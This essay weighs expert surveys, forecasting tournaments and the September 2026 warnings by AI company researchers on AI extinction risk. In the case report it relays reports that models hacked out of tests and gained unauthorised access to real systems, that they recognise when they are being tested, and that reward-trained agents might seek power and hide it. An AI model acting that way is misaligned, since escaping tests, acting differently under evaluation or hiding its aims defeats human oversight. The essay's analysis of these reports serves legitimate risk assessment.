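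Researchers who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. AI Impacts considers this its best evidence against the charge of bias, since such people are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm. This answers the charge well, but it also suggests that the figure probably doesn't come from much analysis. The survey is therefore better evidence that ordinary AI researchers do not dismiss the danger than that its probability is 5%.

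The UCL survey was larger, but according to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people it contacted responded, and the researchers excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. The survey's size doesn't make up for this, because a bias in who responds affects 4,000 answers as much as 400. Similarly, a minister who averages the views of more experts doesn't remove an error they all share.

### 241 language models

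A survey can provide little evidence even when the number asked is known and nearly all of them answer. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question five times each, and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it. The models' answers should not be counted as 241 more opinions. Kauk warns that they are not independent and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts, as well as developers' choices in adjusting the models' behaviour.

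By the formula for the effective number of experts, if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, all 241 together would be about as informative as 1.25 independent models. They may be even less informative to a reader who has already seen the polls, because they add no information for that reader to the extent that they repeat those polls.

Survey respondents can echo earlier polls. The invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey linked to a previous one, and the median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome had been in the news. However, the first survey, in 2016, also found a median of 5%, and its respondents had no earlier AI Impacts figure to copy. Echoing may therefore partly explain the later results, but not the first.

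### Concern without knowledge of the arguments

A researcher can worry about AI without having studied other people's reasons for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. According to the paper's summary, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. It is central to the best-known argument that advanced AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it.

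The 21% figure is probably too low. A table in the same paper shows that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. The main finding holds with either figure, since most respondents did not know the idea well enough to judge an argument based on it.

Respondents also agreed less than the 78% suggests. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the risks deserve some attention but less than they get. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and at most ten of those were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

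Concern of this kind could have several origins, which deserve different weights. Some researchers may be following Hinton and Bengio, in which case their agreement adds nothing for a minister who already knows what those two think. Others may have noticed for themselves that models behave in ways their makers did not intend. This would be private evidence, like a nurse's sense that a patient is not right, and can be worth something even if the researcher has never read the literature. Others may know the argument under a different name. A short interview could separate these groups better than a questionnaire, by asking what the person has seen that worries them and what would make them worry less.

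Experts' lack of concern deserves the same discount as their alarm. A researcher who has never encountered an argument can't have found a flaw in it, so their lack of concern is not a judgment of it. Field found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, and concluded that better communication should start with such concepts. That would follow if learning the arguments makes people worried. But the same correlation could arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, while people who find the subject silly stop reading early.

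The safety researchers, however, knew less than other respondents about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. Someone picking advisers from this sample would often have had to choose between people who knew the argument that AI is dangerous and people who knew more about how the systems work. The most useful opinion would come from someone who knows both and can say which step of the argument they doubt.

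### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tried to deal with this problem in advance. Its organisers used the Delphi method of anonymous rounds with feedback. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. For each of 24 kinds of risk, only participants who said they had relevant knowledge gave detailed ratings, though everyone could state their overall concern.

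For each risk, the experts spread their probability across different levels of harm over the next five years, under each of two scenarios. This separates the likelihood of harm from its size. The organisers also asked separately about who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* breaks responsibility down into an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and how far it causes the harm. A government, for example, could have a strong obligation to address a risk even if it did not cause the risk and has few specialists to deal with it.

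People who think a risk is imaginary are unlikely to spend two years working on it, so restricting each question to knowledgeable people tends to exclude skeptics. The better a panel's members know the arguments for a danger, the more likely they are to have chosen the subject because they already found those arguments convincing. Astrologers would rate astrology's predictions highly for the same reason. A panel could guard against this by recruiting people who have studied a risk and rejected it, and by reporting their answers separately.

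The survey's overall response rate is also unknown. The organisers could trace 826 invitations, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The other 109 of the 272 experts (40%) must have come through channels where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The estimates also cover only the next five years, and an expert who gives a low estimate for that period may still be very concerned about the following twenty.

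*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey that asked national security professionals to compare the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate. A majority put it at or above their tolerance. This is more useful for a decision than a probability alone, because it includes the respondent's own threshold. But a respondent who tolerates a 0.01% risk and one who tolerates 10% could give the same answer at very different levels of danger, so a minister with another threshold would need the estimated risk and the tolerated risk separately. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

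### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

Most surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters, first alone and then in teams, and had months to argue with one another. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease or other large risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests on political and economic questions. The institute offered rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. At the end, the median estimates for AI were:

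| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and the months of discussion had hardly brought the groups together.

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to spend eight weeks finding the source of their disagreement. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, the world's population would stay below a million. Over the course of the exchange, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160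 times the sceptics'.

The institute had picked people for their opposing views, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't measure disagreement in the field. The lack of movement is more informative, because if either side had held decisive evidence that the other lacked, sharing it should have changed some minds. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

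Much of the disagreement seems to have been about which base rate to start from. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require a great deal to go wrong, so they wanted very strong evidence before moving far from a tiny probability. The concerned group thought the arrival of something more capable than people makes the past a poor guide.

The groups' forecasts were closer for a longer period and a broader range of very bad outcomes, including large falls in human wellbeing. The sceptics' median probability of such an outcome in the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Their dispute was therefore partly about how soon and how suddenly AI could do great harm, rather than whether it is dangerous. That difference should matter to a minister planning for the next decade, but it would be wrong to say that the sceptics think AI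 is safe.

### How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Since timing was so important to the disagreement, it helps to know who has been right about the speed of progress. Forecasters have made many predictions about AI's abilities that can now be checked.

In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. The median estimate was 8.6% among AI specialists and 2.3% among superforecasters. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Taken alone, this result favours the specialists' forecast by a factor of about 3.7 (8.6/2.3). Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

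Most AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. They gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in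 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

One early success does not prove a forecast wrong. A forecaster can give an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years and still give it a 10% chance within three. The respondents probably shared whatever assumption misled them, so their roughly 250 answers to the question are closer to one mistake than to 250 separate ones. But the Olympiad result also came sooner than expected.

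The forecasts have also kept moving in the same direction, which good forecasts should not do. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Well-calibrated forecasters are surprised by slow progress as well as fast, because if they can tell which way their next revision will go, they should already have made it.

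Researchers' forecasts have not always been too late, though. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, respondents moved their forecasts later for 15. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. Those who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Respondents expected the full automation of every occupation in 2116, almost seventy years after the automation of every task, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues say that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide.

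### Whether accuracy about capabilities carries over to risk

Someone can foresee rapid AI progress and still be wrong about the danger. The probability of a catastrophe is the chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic puts these chances at 20% and 2%, for a total of 0.4%, and a worried researcher puts them at 80% and 25%, for a total of 20%. If such AI arrives by that date, the first chance becomes 100% for both. The sceptic was wrong about the timing and should raise their estimate fivefold, to 2%, while the worried researcher's estimate rises to 25%. The two still disagree by a factor of more than twelve, and the arrival has provided no direct evidence about who is right on the second chance.

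The sceptic's forecasting record may be indirectly relevant to the 2% estimate. If the estimate also rested partly on a belief that technology changes slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, then being wrong about the speed of progress should weaken it. If it rested on a belief that AI systems will have no goals of their own, progress in mathematics is hardly relevant. A minister can ask the sceptic which belief the estimate rested on.

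When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions, it found no clear relationship between how accurate participants had been and how large they thought the long-term risks were. This is broadly consistent with Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, since predicting how fast benchmark scores will rise and predicting what a powerful system would do are different skills. A track record in forecasting capabilities is a good reason to trust someone's next forecast of capabilities, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of the risk of extinction.

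### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They said that a probability is usually based on past cases, theory or personal judgment. Insurers can count past accidents, but no past cases resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and they regard a number based on it alone as a feeling expressed with false precision.

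Forecasters can earn trust through a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for very rare events. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, supports their doubt. Under it, a forecaster who says p when the true probability is q loses an average of (p − q)² compared with a perfect forecaster. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% loses 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%, a tenfold exaggeration, loses only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold for years and still appear excellent.

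They also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to give them reasons they can examine, and that "experts say 5%" is not one. They do not claim the risk is zero, and they favour precautions that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

AI Impacts offers two replies to this kind of criticism. The first is that the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, even if every individual estimate is poor. People had often said that nobody in the field did, which would be reassuring if it were true. The second is that policy always involves a guess. A minister who declines to act because the probability is unknown behaves exactly like one who believes it is below the threshold for acting. AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are rough, and thinks the best response is urgent and more careful analysis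 rather than action on the exact figures.

The second reply is correct, but it doesn't show that surveys improve the guess. How much they help depends on the precaution. If informed opinion ranges from 0.12% to 20%, the final estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's second study, then a precaution that is worthwhile above 0.1%, as requiring companies to report serious incidents might be, is justified on either estimate, and one that is worthwhile only above 30% is justified on neither. In these cases the minister can decide without knowing who is right. For a precaution with a threshold of 5%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, and averaging them would only hide the disagreement, so the minister has to examine the reasons behind them, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

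When the possible loss is extinction, L can be so large that the threshold C/(C + L) justifies almost any precaution, however burdensome and however weak the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to keep such calculations out of government. A less drastic answer is to include the precaution's own dangers in the calculation, such as the chance that strict controls on AI would concentrate power in a few hands. But those probabilities are no easier to estimate and face the same objection, that they have no past cases, theory or track record to support them. An official who says that the risk of extinction is negligible is also giving a probability without that support.

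## Case report: the warnings by AI company researchers in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

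Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected many of the responses and recorded when they were posted. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Eighty-three minutes after Coxon's post, he replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Anna Wang and Drake Thomas of Anthropic posted similar concerns within a day, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed with Coxon.

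The day after Coxon's post, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, announced that the safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* of a meaningful risk that people would permanently lose control of AI in the very near term.

By Thursday, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

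### What the researchers said

The statements fall into four kinds, which a minister can use in different ways:

| Kind of statement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fear | Thomas said that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Wolfe called the pace of progress terrifying. |
| Probability | Hubinger gave more than 10% over ten years. Christiano gave 4% over one year and 15% over three. |
| Colleagues' views | Coxon said AI's builders believe it could kill everyone. Wang called this a common sentiment among peers. Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. |
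| Checkable claim | Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks said models had hacked their way out of tests. |

The probabilities are for different outcomes. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone, while Christiano's seems to be for a permanent loss of control, after which he thinks most people could die. Christiano's figures imply he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, his figures put the risk over the next two at about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year. Coxon gave no probability, and the word "could" is compatible with 1% or 50%.

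The reports of colleagues' views overlap. Hubinger may be one of the people Coxon had in mind, and Marks and Wang were partly describing the same workplace. A minister who adds these reports to the individual statements will count some people several times.

### The claims that outsiders can check

The most important claim is Hubinger's, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Evidence against it would be a document setting out which tests a system must pass before the company relies on it and what the company would do if the system failed, along with a favourable assessment by competent outsiders. The public material falls well short of that. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make later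 ones safe. Marks said that researchers have only methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour.

The claim that Anthropic has no convincing plan is believable because Anthropic could easily refute it. A company with such a plan would want to show it to investors and regulators. Anthropic might keep some details secret from competitors, but it could still show the plan to a regulator. The lack of a plan doesn't by itself make a disaster likely, since the plan is needed only if someone is close to building superintelligence.

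The other claims vary in how much support they have:

- **Models have broken out of tests.** PBS reports that both companies announced over the summer that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Full logs would show how far the design of the tests contributed.
- **Models know when someone is testing them.** Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that this is now a daily fact of the work. Transcripts of the models' reasoning would bear on it, as would a comparison of how models behave in tests they recognise and tests they don't. If they behave better when they recognise a test, a good result is weak evidence of safety.
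- **Senior employees are more worried.** An anonymous staff survey, broken down by rank, would settle this. The July open letter can't, although some of its signatories were senior.
- **Neither company is acting responsibly.** This is partly a value judgment. Records of safety reviews that managers cut short to meet a deadline would support it, but Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His concern was that pressure would make it do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February.

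### Whether the others copied Coxon

Hubinger could not have investigated Coxon's claim from scratch in 83 minutes, so he either copied a belief or disclosed one he already had. It is much more likely that he already had it. Preventing this kind of disaster was Hubinger's job, and it had been Turner's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned about self-improving AI two days before Coxon resigned. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. Christiano's appointment must have taken more than a day to arrange, so Coxon's statement probably had little influence on his.

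Wolfe's reply to Hubinger's post is some evidence that he was not just following the crowd. He said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction, whereas someone following the crowd could have repeated the 10%.

Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already said what Coxon said. Saying it seems to have become easier, however. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If that is true, they had been behaving like the students in the smoke-filled room, and one public resignation made it easier to speak. But an employee who thought the danger was negligible had good reason to keep quiet that week. The replies therefore show that some people inside the companies held the belief, but not how common it was. In *One resignation turned the embers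 of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who knows many people in the field, thinks a substantial group shares Coxon's views but is not sure it is a majority.

There was probably no cascade in September, but the people who disclosed old beliefs then may have copied them from one another in a slow cascade over the previous decade. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and Amodei had debated strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013. Lambert says that people at the leading companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress.

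Someone who has changed their mind can help to rule this out by saying what changed it. Christiano wrote that he *now* sees a near-term risk because of the recent trajectory of AI's capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. One commenter on his statement remembered him as the leading defender of the view that alignment was relatively easy. But he had once put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, so he may have changed his mind mainly about how soon the danger will arrive.

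### Marketing, distraction and regulatory capture

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings appeared. Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Many critics therefore suspected a commercial motive, and Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sets out three versions of the charge:

- **Marketing.** If AI is clever enough to kill everyone, it must be clever enough to run an office.
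- **Distraction.** Talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, names data centres and AI weapons.
- **Regulatory capture.** If AI is dangerous, governments may decide to trust only a few large, well-connected companies with it.

Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, citing the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics. This is a good test, because if a commercial motive inflated the alarm, people with the motive should be more alarmed than people without it. Alexander weakens the point by saying that Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, was not affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton no longer has that job to protect, and he told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

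Alexander also replies that company leaders held these views before they had companies. A record from October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the risk from superintelligence when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety. Amodei therefore very probably did not invent the danger to sell Claude, but his company could still choose when and how to talk about it with its own interests in mind.

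Alexander's remaining reply is that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. The reaction to the warnings supports him if the supposed aim was marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport welcomed a call to boycott both companies' products and suggested that Congress should act next. Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss as a motive, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that hurt its rivals. A minister can check whether a proposed rule would restrict the company that proposed it. If the rule would mainly burden smaller competitors, the minister has a reason to rewrite it, but not to disbelieve the danger.

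Michael had motives too. He was in charge of speeding up the US military's adoption of AI, and had helped lead talks with Anthropic that collapsed over the company's demand for extra safeguards. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and the two were in court when he spoke. His calm deserves the same scrutiny as Coxon's alarm. In his remarks, he did not answer the claim that nobody has a plan.

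### What Coxon and Anthropic gave up

Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, and that Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and received the shares too. He also said he was leaving the industry. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, but thinks nobody, including Coxon, expected the resignation to spread so far, which would make attention a weaker motive than it later seemed. But Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, which would rise in value if his warning made AI look powerful and fall if it led to strict regulation.

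His resignation is strong evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right or that the colleagues whose beliefs he described are sincere. Thomas wrote that he would burn all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but nobody can make that trade with him, so he gave up nothing by offering it. Hubinger took more of a risk by saying publicly, while still employed at Anthropic, that the company had no plan.

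Newport complains that these researchers fear a catastrophe but have no interest in stopping. Their decision to stay is weak evidence of whether they are sincere, because a researcher who isn't frightened has a reason to keep working, and so does a frightened one who thinks a less careful rival would take the lead.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for slower AI development. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than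 a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from building more capable models to safety work.

The delay is weaker evidence of belief in the danger than the resignation is. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and a public delay could win goodwill from politicians who were considering new rules. A company that did not believe in the danger might therefore have accepted a six-week delay.

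In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. By that estimate, a six-week delay provides very little protection, though it could still be a real sacrifice for Anthropic.

### Critics who address the argument

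Christiano argues that AI may soon automate AI research, and that the improved systems would then do still better research, which could produce superintelligence within months. He says the evidence on the strength of this feedback loop is very uncertain. He also argues that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

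The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes the first step. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery, such as their training algorithms, but denies that this is close to a self-sustaining process. He compares building such a process to attempts to make life from simple chemicals, in which reactions that work alone can fail when combined. He also asks what objective a machine could optimise to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. AI's recent proofs of famous theorems aren't counterexamples, because he distinguishes proving theorems from inventing the concepts behind them. But Christiano's scenario may not require an invention on the scale of calculus, since a long series of ordinary improvements could produce very capable systems.

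Lambert expects AI to speed up research by less than the companies think, because people would still have to make many decisions and allocate resources. He acknowledges that researchers at these companies have forecast AI's capabilities better than he has. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He thinks the summer's hacking incidents involved an unusual kind of agent, given hacking tools and few restrictions and left unsupervised for days, and he wants companies to stop developing such agents. His remedy would make sense even to someone who considers extinction impossible.

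The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last across many tasks at once, and that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated the next one. Alexander is more convincing on whether AI will keep improving. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a system that must wait for laboratory results can't make discoveries as fast as it can think. This would limit progress in biology more than in software, where experiments can be quick.

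Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly asked where their claims came from. He is right that skill at training models is not the same as skill at predicting what they will do to society. He also says that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public, but his own examples include warnings by Stephen Hawking and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, neither of whom was selling AI.

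Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. This warning is about how governments divide their attention, and it could be true whether or not the danger of extinction is real. A minister who puts that danger at 2% still has to plan for job losses, which are much more likely.

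### A worked update

Suppose that before hearing any of these warnings, the minister thought there was a 2% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction within ten years. Suppose also that researchers like these would be worried enough to speak up 80% of the time if the danger were real, and 40% of the time if it were not, because the culture Lambert describes would frighten many of them anyway. One warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Because the researchers share so many sources, assume that all their warnings together count as only two independent ones. The odds become 1/49 × 2 × 2, or 4 to 49, which is a probability of 7.5%.

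Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Range | Probability of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2% to 10% | 0.8% to 31% |
| Chance that researchers would be worried if the danger were not real | 60% to 20% | 3.5% to 25% |
| Number of independent warnings | 1 to 3 | 3.9% to 14% |
| Share of unworried researchers who feign worry | 30% to none | 4.3% to 7.5% |

Whether the researchers were sincere matters least here, although it was the main subject of public argument. Even if they had all feigned worry, the minister's probability would only return to 2%. It would also return to 2% if the minister already knew from surveys and open letters how worried such researchers were. The worst mistake would be to treat the nine people on Zeteo's list as independent, which would raise the probability to 91%.

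The base rate matters most. There are no past cases to count, so the minister has to estimate it from the argument. Suppose that the disaster can happen only if AI rapidly accelerates its own development, and that there is then a 20% chance of losing control. A base rate of 2% means a 10% chance of rapid acceleration. Someone persuaded by Klainerman might put that chance at 1%, for a base rate of 0.2%, while someone persuaded by Christiano might put it at 50%, for a base rate of 10%. The whole range in the first row can therefore come from disagreement about one step of the argument. More resignations over the same concern would do little to settle that disagreement. It would help more to measure how much faster AI research goes as AI does more of the work, and a government could require the companies to report those measurements.
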